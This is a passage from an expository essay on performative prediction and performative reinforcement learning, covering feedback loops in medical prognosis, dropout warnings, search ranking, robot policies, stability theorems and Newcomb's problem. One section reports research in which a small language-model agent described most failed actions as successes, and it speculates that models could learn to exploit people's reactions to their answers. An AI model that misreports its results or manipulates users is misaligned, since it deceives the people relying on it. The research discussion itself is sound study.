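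*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. Suppose doctors deny ECMO to anyone with a predicted survival below 10%, and the model puts stem-cell transplant patients in that group. If better machines could now save some of them, nobody would find out. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* points out that even a correct forecast can hinder learning. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who would have died anyway, the forecast changes only how the patient dies, but the doctors don't learn whether the treatment would have worked.

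One remedy is to forecast the outcome under each treatment. A forecast of "40% with radiotherapy and 20% without it" stays true whatever the doctors decide. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) illustrates this with an epidemic in which the government imposes restrictions exactly when it expects an outbreak, and restrictions always prevent one. Any single yes-or-no forecast is then wrong, but a forecast of an outbreak without restrictions and none with them is correct. This works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision, which would not be true if reading the forecast discouraged patients.

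A forecaster of this kind has to know a causal effect. The hospital can't learn that effect from its new records alone, because nobody with a fast-growing tumour now gets radiotherapy. Comparing them with the old records would help, though other things may have changed in the meantime. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen caregivers and compares their patients with those of the other caregivers.

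### Why ordinary records hide a forecast's effect

Suppose a school forecasts each pupil's exam mark and shows the forecast to the teachers. The forecast $\hat y$ always equals last year's mark $x$, and the exam mark $y$, on average, does too. Perhaps the forecasts have no effect and pupils just repeat their earlier performance. Or perhaps half of each mark comes from the pupil's ability and half from what the teachers expect:

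$$y=x\qquad\text{or}\qquad y=\tfrac12x+\tfrac12\hat y.$$

Since $\hat y=x$ for every pupil, both equations fit the records equally well, and records of more pupils would not help tell them apart. The equations make different predictions only for rules that the school hasn't tried. If the school added 10 to every forecast, marks would stay the same according to the first equation and rise by 5 according to the second.

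Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that the problem is general. They want to know the average outcome for people with features $x$ when someone sets their forecast to $\hat y$ from outside,

$$M(x,\hat y)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,\ do(\hat Y=\hat y)].$$

A deterministic predictor gives the same forecast to everyone with the same features. Its records therefore contain only one forecast for each $x$, and without further assumptions we can't infer from them what would happen under a different forecast. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang identify three conditions under which the records are enough to infer this.

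The simplest is randomness. If the school tosses a coin for each pupil and adds 10 to the forecast on heads, pupils with the same past mark get one of two forecasts, and the difference in average exam marks between the two groups is the effect of the higher forecast. The school can then predict the results of any new rule that uses only forecasts it has already tried on similar pupils. Some predictors are already random because their owners add noise to protect privacy. A bank that set interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment would face regulatory obstacles.

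We can also detect a forecast's effect when the forecast follows a more complicated pattern than the relation it is meant to capture. Suppose the school forecasts $x^2/100$ for a pupil whose past mark is $x$, and we know that ability's contribution to the exam mark is linear in $x$. Any curve in the exam marks must then come from the forecasts. If half of each forecast were added to the exam mark, pupils with past marks of 20, 40 and 60 might average 12, 28 and 48, and we could calculate the size of the effect from the unequal steps of 16 and 20. But if ability's contribution were curved, we would mistake that curve for an effect of the forecast.

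The third condition is that forecasts come in a few categories. Suppose the school labels everyone with a past mark below 50 "at risk". Pupils with past marks of 49 and 51 are almost alike but get different labels, so a jump in later exam marks at that cutoff measures the label's effect. Applying this result to a pupil with a past mark of 20 requires assuming that the label affects everyone equally.

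All these methods need a record of the forecasts, which many datasets omit. A learner that sees only past marks and exam marks will predict badly when the school changes its forecasting rule. In the example, if the teachers' expectations matter, adding 10 to the forecasts makes the learner's predictions wrong by 5 marks for every pupil.

But recording the forecasts isn't always enough. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang simulated how people respond to income forecasts, using 200,000 records from US census data. When both the forecasts and the outcomes depended linearly on the features, a learner that used the forecasts as an extra input did worse under a new predictor than a learner that ignored them. It had attributed the whole outcome to the forecast, like someone who concluded from the school's records that $y=\hat y$. When the forecasts contained even a little random noise, it recovered their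 true effect.

These results assume that a forecast changes only the outcome of the person it concerns. The assumption fails when loan applicants change their features to get a better score. It also fails if giving one pupil more help leaves a school with less for another.

### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin ran a system that forecast whether each pupil in grades five to eight would finish high school on time. It used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance and family income, and labelled each pupil as low, moderate or high risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the eighth-grade forecasts for about 215,000 pupils.

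The system ranked pupils well, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of those labelled low risk graduated on time, compared with 83% at moderate risk and fewer than 70% at high risk. But the state wanted the warnings to prevent dropouts, which would make the high-risk label less accurate. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives hospital readmission as a similar case, in which a warning leads to follow-up care that keeps the patient out of hospital. The more such warnings help, the smaller the differences in outcomes between the risk groups become.

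The forecasts were also too pessimistic. Among pupils who actually had an 80% chance of graduating, the system put the chance at about 35% for white pupils and about 60% for the others. The warnings could explain this pessimism only if they had an enormous effect on graduation.

Perdomo and colleagues measured the effect by comparing graduation rates just above and just below the threshold for the high-risk label. A pupil was labelled high risk if the forecast, plus an error margin of about 0.03, was less than 0.785. Pupils on either side of this threshold had similar attendance, backgrounds and schools, so which of them got the label was close to random. The comparison included only pupils within 0.01 of the threshold, in districts that logged in to the system at least once a year. Perdomo and colleagues made the same comparison at the threshold between low and moderate risk.

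| Change of label | Pupils compared | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to 7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to 11.6 |

Both results are consistent with no effect. The study is also weak evidence that the high-risk label did nothing, because with so few pupils near the line it could reliably detect only an effect of about ten points or more. When Perdomo and colleagues included pupils up to 0.02 from the line, the estimate for the high-risk label fell to 2.4 points.

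Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts themselves affected graduation. The state trained a new model every year, so pupils with the same features could get different forecasts in different years. If the forecasts did affect graduation, adding them to the features should have made it easier to predict who graduated. Adding them barely changed the AUC, which was 0.863 with the forecasts and 0.862 without them. The researchers caution that the yearly models may have been too similar for this test to work.

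Even a precise estimate at the threshold would not show the effect of a warning on a pupil with a forecast of 30%, or how pupils would have done if the system had never existed. It would also leave the reason for the effect unclear. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state never told schools how to act on the scores and kept no systematic record of what they did. If the effect was zero, schools may have done nothing, or tried to help and failed.

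The forecaster could rank pupils well without modeling any of this. Its training data also lagged by years, because the state had to wait to see who graduated. The model for 2020–21 was trained on pupils who were in eighth grade between 2011–12 and 2015–16. Any effect of a warning would reach the training data about five years later, as part of the graduation rate of pupils with the same features.

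Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have targeted help just as well without individual forecasts. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about schools and districts, then looked at the 11% of pupils each model ranked most at risk. The graduation rate was 61% in the first model's group and 68% in the second's. If help raises each pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points, it produces the same number of extra graduates in either group. This argument assumes that help works equally well in both groups, which risk forecasts don't measure. It also relies on the wide differences between Wisconsin's school districts, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against applying it to somewhere like New York City without further work.

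### Rearranged search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, got a much clearer answer about search engines by running a randomised experiment. They recruited 85 volunteers to install a browser extension that could rearrange a page of search results before it appeared. For each Google search, the extension randomly left the page alone, swapped two of the first three results, hid advertisements and shopping boxes, or did both. It took about 40 milliseconds, and users in an initial test showed no sign of noticing. Over five months, the researchers collected 45,625 usable clicks, nearly all of them on Google.

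Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when it swapped places with the second result, and about 16% when it swapped with the third. Advertisements and boxes made the effect larger. On searches where Google normally showed a shopping box, moving the top result down one place and adding advertisements and boxes to the page together cut its clicks by 66%.

Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average. If a search engine ranked results by clicks, its own data would therefore support most of these orders, and Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt describe them as close to performatively stable. Relevance still mattered, since Google's first choice got more clicks at the top than its second or third choice did when placed there. But if an engine always showed the same order for the same search, its click data wouldn't show how much of the difference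 in clicks was due to relevance and how much to position.

The experiment also gives a measure of how much influence a search engine has. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the largest average change in people's data that it could cause by acting differently. For a search engine, this is

$$\text{power}=\max_{a}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Pr\bigl[z_i(a)\neq z_i(a_0)\bigr],$$

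where $a_0$ is the current arrangement, $a$ runs over the alternatives and $n$ is the number of searches. Here $z_i(a)$ is 1 if the user who makes search $i$ clicks on Google's original top result under arrangement $a$, and 0 otherwise. The definition takes the largest effect of any alternative, so measuring one alternative gives a lower bound. The swap with the third result implies that Google's power over clicks on its top result is at least 0.27 for these users. The true figure may be higher even for that swap, because the formula counts every change. If a swap led a tenth of users to start clicking on a result and another tenth to stop, its total clicks would stay the same, but the swap would add up to a power of 0.2.

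We can be less sure how far these numbers apply elsewhere. The volunteers were people the researchers knew or contacted by email, although the European Commission reported a similar effect in Britain for a move of two places. The Bing results come from only about 600 searches. Estimating how much of a website's traffic Google could redirect also requires knowing what share of the site's visitors come from Google. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt give a hypothetical example in which 80% do, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. Google could then redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

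The experiment also assumes that rearranging the results of one search does not affect what people do in the next. The swaps were surprises, like the inflation surprises that lower unemployment. People click on the top result partly because they trust Google to put good results there. If Google swapped the results of every search for a year, that trust might fade and the top position might have less effect on what people click, which a short experiment on a few users cannot measure.

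### Language models that predict what their actions will do

In both field studies, researchers measured an effect that the system did not need to model. Some experiments from 2026 test whether language models can predict what will happen when they act.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes language models trained to predict how software environments respond to commands. The researchers then gave the models tasks in a computer terminal. They searched the models' written reasoning for explicit predictions of the terminal's output and compared each one with the actual output. They concluded that training on prediction improved the models' performance because it helped them predict results before acting.

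*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) gives reason for caution about that conclusion. Its agents imagine the result of each possible action and then score the actions. In one task, an agent looking for a CD considered going to a bin it was already at. The move would have changed nothing, but the agent imagined arriving and finding the CD. Its score for the move rose from 6.82 to 7.47, above the score of the best action. When the agent saw the true result instead, the score fell to 5.04.

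Llama-8B, a small model, described 86% of failed actions as if they had succeeded. Two larger models recognised failures mostly when they had already ranked the failed action last. The researchers concluded that an agent's simulations mainly restate its existing beliefs. Restating them can still help the agent choose, so better choices after a simulation are weak evidence that it predicted the results correctly.

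A model may also need to know what outputs it will produce in order to anticipate their effects. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations, including whether they would give in when a user pushed back. The correlation between predicted and actual behaviour was 0.04, or 0.24 when the models could see the exact test items. Asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave a correlation of 0.28. The models had some idea of how AI agents behave, but showed no detectable extra knowledge of themselves.

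None of these three experiments tested whether a model can predict how people will react to its answers. A terminal responds to a command in the same way whatever the model usually does, while people may learn what to expect from a model and change their behaviour. *Joint Scoring Rules* suggests that a language model could begin to exploit such reactions without being trained to. If it was trained only on historical data, its forecasts could not have affected that data, and training would not have determined how it should behave once it knew that its forecasts could affect outcomes.

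Training can also change what a model is being trained to predict. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict some narrow parts of that behaviour, but the training also changed how they behaved.

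## A policy trained in an environment that reacts to it

A factory robot that finds a stopped machine can ring for an engineer or attempt the repair alone. Alone, it succeeds half the time. An engineer who comes always fixes the machine, but the engineers are busy and tend to ignore a bell that rings too often. Suppose that if the robot's policy is to ring at a share $\theta$ of stoppages, an engineer answers each ring with probability

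$$f(\theta)=0.9-0.6\,\theta.$$

The share of stoppages that end in a repair is then

$$\theta f(\theta)+\tfrac12(1-\theta)=0.5+0.4\,\theta-0.6\,\theta^2.$$

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) gives a general definition of such problems. The transition probabilities and rewards depend on the policy, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$. As with predictions, a policy is stable if no other policy would do better in the environment it produces, and optimal if no other policy would do better when each is judged in the environment that it produces itself.

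The only stable policy for this robot is to ring at two thirds of stoppages. Engineers then answer half the rings, so ringing is no better than working alone. The robot repairs 50% of the machines, as many as it would without a bell. The optimal policy is to ring at one third of stoppages. Engineers then answer 70% of the rings, and the robot repairs 56.7% of the machines.

### Retraining the policy

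Simple retraining never reaches the stable policy. If the robot never rings, engineers would answer 90% of rings, so its best response is to ring every time. Once it does, they answer only 30%, so its best response is to stop ringing, and the cycle repeats.

Mandal and colleagues prevent this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, equal to $\lambda/2$ times the sum of the squared frequencies with which the policy takes each action in each state. The penalty favours policies that spread their choices. For the bell, each round of retraining then gives

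$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\tfrac12+\frac{0.4-0.6\,\theta}{2\lambda}.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the robot's distance from its resting point shrinks to 30% of its previous size every round, and it settles at $\theta=0.54$.

Mandal and colleagues prove that retraining converges in any finite environment that responds smoothly enough, provided that

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

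Here $S$ is the number of states, and $\varepsilon_r$ and $\varepsilon_p$ limit how strongly the rewards and transition probabilities respond to a change in the policy's behaviour. The condition is severe. With ten states, $\gamma=0.9$, fixed transitions and $\varepsilon_r=0.01$, $\lambda$ must exceed about 76,000. If no single reward is above 1, the total discounted reward is at most 10, so with $\lambda$ this large the rewards would hardly affect the policy. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extended the convergence result to environments with very many states that a few features can describe.

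In practice, much weaker penalties can be enough for retraining to settle. Mandal and colleagues simulated a learner that steers a figure across a grid while other agents can override its moves. These agents plan with slightly different maps and adjust to the learner's policy after each round. With $\lambda=1$, retraining settled when the other agents adjusted gradually, but not when they switched abruptly to whatever looked best.

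In that test, the learner received the exact new transition probabilities and rewards after every round. When it had to estimate them from sampled runs, it ended up near the stable policy, and more runs brought it closer. The theorem for this case assumes that the current policy at least occasionally tries whatever the next policy will favour. A retraining robot therefore needs good information about its present environment, but it does not need a model of how the engineers respond to other policies.

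### The survival chain

Farina and Perdomo showed that a forecaster can always find a stable mixture of models, no matter how its audience reacts. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* proves that this guarantee does not hold for policies that make several decisions in a row. In its counterexample, the agent has to survive a chain of steps.

Suppose the robot carries a part past two junctions, going left or right at each. Every morning it draws a policy at random from a mixture. A saboteur reads that day's policy and blocks either both left turns or both right turns, whichever is worse for the robot. If the robot tries to take a blocked turn, the delivery fails.

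Whatever its policy, the robot gets through at most a quarter of the time. If it goes left at the two junctions with probabilities $y_1$ and $y_2$, it succeeds with probability $y_1y_2$ when the right turns are blocked and $(1-y_1)(1-y_2)$ when the left turns are. The product of these is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. But on any given morning, either "always left" or "always right" would have worked, so one of these two policies would have succeeded on at least half the mornings, whatever mixture the robot used. With ten junctions, the robot succeeds with probability at most 1/1,024, and one of the two fixed routes would still have worked at least half the time.

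A mixture is globally stable if no single policy would have done better on average in the environments that the mixture produced. Local stability is a weaker condition. For a mixture $\mu$, both conditions require

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim\mu}\sum_s d(s)\,\Delta_\pi(s,\pi')$$

to be zero. $\Delta_\pi(s,\pi')$ is the gain from choosing as $\pi'$ does in state $s$ and then continuing with $\pi$. For global stability, $d(s)$ is how often $\pi'$ would visit the state, and for local stability it is how often $\pi$ does.

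A robot could go left at each junction with probability 0.51 on half the mornings and 0.49 on the others. The saboteur always blocks the side the robot is slightly more likely to take that morning, so the robot gets through 24.0% of the time. Going left every time at the first junction, and changing nothing else, would raise this only to 24.5%. This gain disappears as the two probabilities approach one half, so the robot's policy can be arbitrarily close to locally stable. Going left at both junctions would raise its success rate to 50%, but local stability only covers changes to one decision at a time.

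A simple learning rule reaches local stability no matter how the environment responds. After each deployment, the rule shifts probability in each state towards the actions that had the highest value, with larger shifts in states the robot visited more. It uses only information about the environments the robot has already produced.

A policy can be the robot's best choice without being globally stable. Tossing a coin at each junction gets the robot through a quarter of the time, the most any policy can achieve against this saboteur. "Always left" looks better only because the comparison leaves the blocks where they were. The example also depends on what the saboteur knows. If it knew only the mixture, the robot could toss a single coin each morning to choose between "always left" and "always right", and would get through half the time.

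The paper shows that approximate global stability is possible if the policy has a limited effect on the transition probabilities. If these probabilities stay within a total distance $\varepsilon_P$ of some fixed reference under every policy, a similar learning rule reduces the global shortfall to at most $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^3$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon_P=0.01$, this bound is 9, out of a maximum total reward of 10, so the guarantee is weak.

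The paper also gives a lower bound of $\gamma\varepsilon_P/(8(1-\gamma))$, about 0.011 here, and describes the error floor as unavoidable. But the proof applies only to learners with limited data, about 8,300 runs for 20 actions. Its example involves a single decision, where local and global stability coincide, so more data would eventually remove the shortfall. The survival chain gives a floor that more data cannot remove, about 0.005 for twenty steps at the same $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_P$. The lowest shortfall a learner can guarantee in every such environment is therefore between 0.005 and 9.

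### Searching for the optimal policy

*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, by Chen and Huang (2025), describes a method that accounts for the environment's response. The method shifts the policy slightly in a random direction and in the opposite direction, deploys both versions, and compares their total rewards. Averaging many of these comparisons estimates the direction in which reward rises fastest.

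A robot that rings at half of all stoppages could try 45% and 55%. It would repair 55.85% of machines at the lower rate and 53.85% at the higher one, so the slope is $-0.02/0.1=-0.2$, and it should ring less. A retraining robot would ring more, because engineers answer 60% of rings and it succeeds only 50% of the time alone. The true slope is this advantage of 0.1 minus a loss of 0.3, which arises because engineers become less responsive as the robot rings more. Comparing the two rates measures only the total, so the robot can improve its policy without knowing that the engineers react.

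The final policy may nevertheless reveal how they react. Suppose an observer knows that ringing at one third of stoppages is optimal, and that engineers answer 70% of the rings. At an optimum between the extremes the slope of the reward is zero, so

$$f(\theta)-0.5+\theta f'(\theta)=0,$$

which gives $f'(1/3)=-0.6$. Performative optimality has revealed a causal effect, though only for small changes to this policy. If the best policy had been to ring every time, the observer could have inferred only an inequality, as with the newspaper that printed a forecast of 1.

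Chen and Huang prove that the search gets within $\epsilon$ of the best policy after roughly $1/\epsilon^4$ evaluations, so halving the permitted error takes about sixteen times as many. Each evaluation involves deploying a policy and waiting for the environment to respond. Their proof requires that the environment responds smoothly, that every policy visits every state regularly, and that the bonus for random behaviour is large compared with the strength of the response. In their simulation, the method earned more reward than retraining.

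### One model for many goals

The theorem about robots with many goals shows how to recover a single set of transition probabilities from choices made in pursuit of different goals. But the engineers' response rate depends on how often the robot rings. Suppose the robot must predict in one test how many engineers will come if it rings at every stoppage, and in another how many will come if it rings at one stoppage in ten. A perfect robot's choices would imply a response rate of 0.3 in the first test and 0.84 in the second. Both rates are correct, but they describe different environments, so no single probability fits both.

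To pass both tests without practice, though, the robot would have to know more about the engineers than it would in a fixed environment. It would need to know two points on the response curve, or the whole curve if it were tested at every ringing rate. The theorem does not establish this, because its proof assumes that the probabilities stay the same when the goal changes.

### Adding memory to the state

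The best defence of the theorem is that the engineers respond to what the robot has done, so a better description of the environment would include their memory. Suppose they remember the last ten stoppages and answer with probability $0.9-0.6\,m$, where $m$ is the share of those stoppages at which the robot rang. If we add the robot's last ten choices to the state, the rules are constant again. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* cites similar work on "stateful" performative prediction, where people respond to the history of deployed models.

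In this example the defence works. The robot can reset the engineers' memory by not ringing for ten stoppages, so it can reach every state repeatedly. If it is competent at enough long goals in the enlarged environment, the theorem applies, and an observer can recover the response rate for each value of $m$. The robot must then have learned how its own past behaviour affects the engineers. This knowledge is also useful, because ringing at every third stoppage gets 57.3% of machines repaired, slightly more than ringing at random a third of the time.

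The theorem's conditions are harder to meet when people have longer memories. Ten remembered choices multiply the number of states by 1,024, and thirty multiply it by more than a billion. If the engineers never forget anything, the same state never occurs twice, and the robot cannot make the repeated attempts that the proof uses.

The robot may also be unable to observe what the engineers remember. It can record its own rings, but not what the engineers tell each other about them. Cifuentes's version of the theorem allows for hidden states, but the goals it uses still refer to those states, so someone testing the robot would need to know what the engineers remember.

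Irreversible effects are a more serious problem. Suppose the engineers disconnect the bell for good after three false alarms in a row. Adding the disconnection to the state keeps the rules fixed, as with the reset button that wears out, but no action reconnects the bell. The robot's chance of completing a goal that needs fifty rings depends on both the response rate and the risk of losing the bell, so an observer can no longer infer the response rate from the number of successes at which the robot changes its choice. Nayebi's bets against a lottery need only one attempt, so an observer could still use them to measure how likely engineers are to answer the first ring, provided the engineers didn't react to the bet.

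An environment may be just as hard for the agent to learn even when a larger description makes its rules fixed. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* also presents the survival chain as a game in which a second player chooses which side to block. The rules of this game never change, but a mixture can be exactly locally stable and far from globally stable.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, by Trivedi and colleagues (2026), gives three reasons why a system may be unable to model the people who respond to it. Nobody has records of how people respond to a new system, people may react to the system's predictions, and their responses can combine in an enormous number of ways. These are good reasons to doubt that a robot could respond correctly the first time, but they do not show that it could do so without knowing how people will respond.

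Learning fixed rules from one's own experience can also fail. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, study an agent that alternates between fitting a model to its experience and planning with that model. Its true environment never changes, but its policy determines what data it gets. They suggest three conditions under which the policy would affect only how often the agent sees each transition, and not which ones it sees or what its model converges to:

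- The model is a table with an entry for every transition, so it can represent the true rules.
- The agent infers the hidden state from its observations as accurately as possible.
- Every policy it deploys visits all the states.

The government with a single-slope Phillips curve failed the first condition. The hospital stopped giving radiotherapy to patients with fast-growing tumours, so it no longer had the data that the third condition is meant to guarantee. Milosevic and colleagues do not prove that the agent's model converges even when all three conditions hold, and they consider full coverage unlikely in complex environments.

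In a simulation on a 100-square grid, an agent that planned to visit unfamiliar states learned the rules faster than three alternatives. One alternative sought only reward, but it had no reason to prefer any outcome in the test, so its slow learning is weak evidence about reward-seeking agents in general.

### When the environment responds to the policy itself

Memory cannot help an agent when the environment responds before the agent acts. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take only an opaque box, or take both it and a transparent box containing a small sum. A predictor has already put a large sum in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the agent to take both.

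Adding the policy to the state would give the enlarged environment fixed rules. But no action would lead from one policy's states to another's, so the environment would fail the reachability condition.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Newcomb's problem with 1 dollar in the transparent box and either 10 dollars or nothing in the opaque one. The predictor reads the probability $p$ that the agent takes only the opaque box. A perfect predictor then predicts one-boxing with probability $p$, independently of what the agent does on that occasion.

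| Probability of one-boxing | Average reward when it takes one box | Average reward when it takes both | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 1.9 |

Taking both boxes earns one dollar more at every probability. A value-based learner, which estimates the value of each action and favours the best one, will therefore shift towards taking both. As it does, the opaque box is empty more often and the average payoff of each choice falls. The learner ends up with about 1 dollar a round, although it could have earned 10 by always taking one box.

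Bell and colleagues proved in 2021 that this is a general problem. Aryal and colleagues explain that a value-based learner whose environment reacts to its policy can converge only to a ratifiable policy and may never reach an optimal one. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is best given the environment that the policy produces. For a single decision, ratifiability is the same as performative stability.

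The result depends on how the learner evaluates its options and on what the predictor foresees. A learner that compared whole policies, as in the search for the best ringing rate, would earn 4.6 dollars a round at $p=0.4$ and 6.4 at $p=0.6$, so it could gradually move to always taking one box. If the predictor foresaw each individual action, taking one box would earn 10 dollars and taking both would earn 1, so even a value-based learner would correctly take one box.

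Aryal and colleagues tested an agent based on infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory for agents that may be unable to represent the true environment. The agent can consider several hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward. It chose optimally in Newcomb's problem, taking one box when the predictor's accuracy was above 55% and both boxes when the accuracy was below that.

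The experiment gave the agent the full payoff table and the predictor's accuracy, so the agent had nothing to learn and no uncertainty about the rules to handle with worst-case reasoning. It succeeded because it compared whole policies using a correct model of how the predictor responds to them.

An observer could announce different sums in the transparent box and work out from such an agent's choices what accuracy $\alpha$ it assumes the predictor has. Taking one box is better when the transparent box holds $x$ dollars and $10(2\alpha-1)>x$. If the agent switches to taking both boxes at 8 dollars, it is acting as if $\alpha=0.9$. The agent would have to know the predictor's true accuracy to choose correctly for every announced sum without practice.

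In another experiment, the infra-Bayesian agent did have to learn, but the environment didn't respond to its policy. It chose between two arms that gave a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.7, and in risky worlds the better arm sometimes gave a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the agent's median regret was 9.6, compared with 610 for a Bayesian agent that initially believed 99% were safe. When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The infra-Bayesian agent's caution protected it from a wrong belief about the risk but increased its regret when the danger was rare.

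### Whether stronger optimisers cause larger shifts

Trivedi and colleagues argue that more capable systems will provoke larger responses. The more thoroughly a system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour.

The bell example shows how this could happen. Suppose the robot's records come from a trial in which it rarely rang the bell and engineers answered 90% of the time. A weak optimiser might raise its ringing rate to 40%, predicting that it would repair 66% of machines, but it would repair 56.4%. A thorough optimiser would ring every time and predict a repair rate of 90%, but it would repair only 30%.

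*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* calls a policy self-undermining if the change that most improves its score on past data lowers its score after deployment. The paper sketches a proof that this happens when other agents adapt smoothly and their adaptation hurts the system enough to outweigh the direct benefit of the change. This is correct, but the proof assumes that the adaptation is strong without connecting its strength to the system's ability. The argument about capability depends on that connection.

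The paper's evidence has the same gap, since none of it compares the responses to weaker and stronger optimisers. The paper cites studies in which people who relied on satellite navigation formed weaker mental maps, and others in which pricing algorithms adapted to each other. These studies support the claim that people and software adapt to the systems around them. Adaptation can also help a system, as it would if the engineers came to trust the robot's judgement and answered more of its rings.

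The argument is most convincing for systems that optimise harder against old records without learning how people respond. A more capable system could also use its ability to learn how they respond. A robot that compares whole policies would stop at a ringing rate of one third, and the engineers would still answer 70% of its rings.
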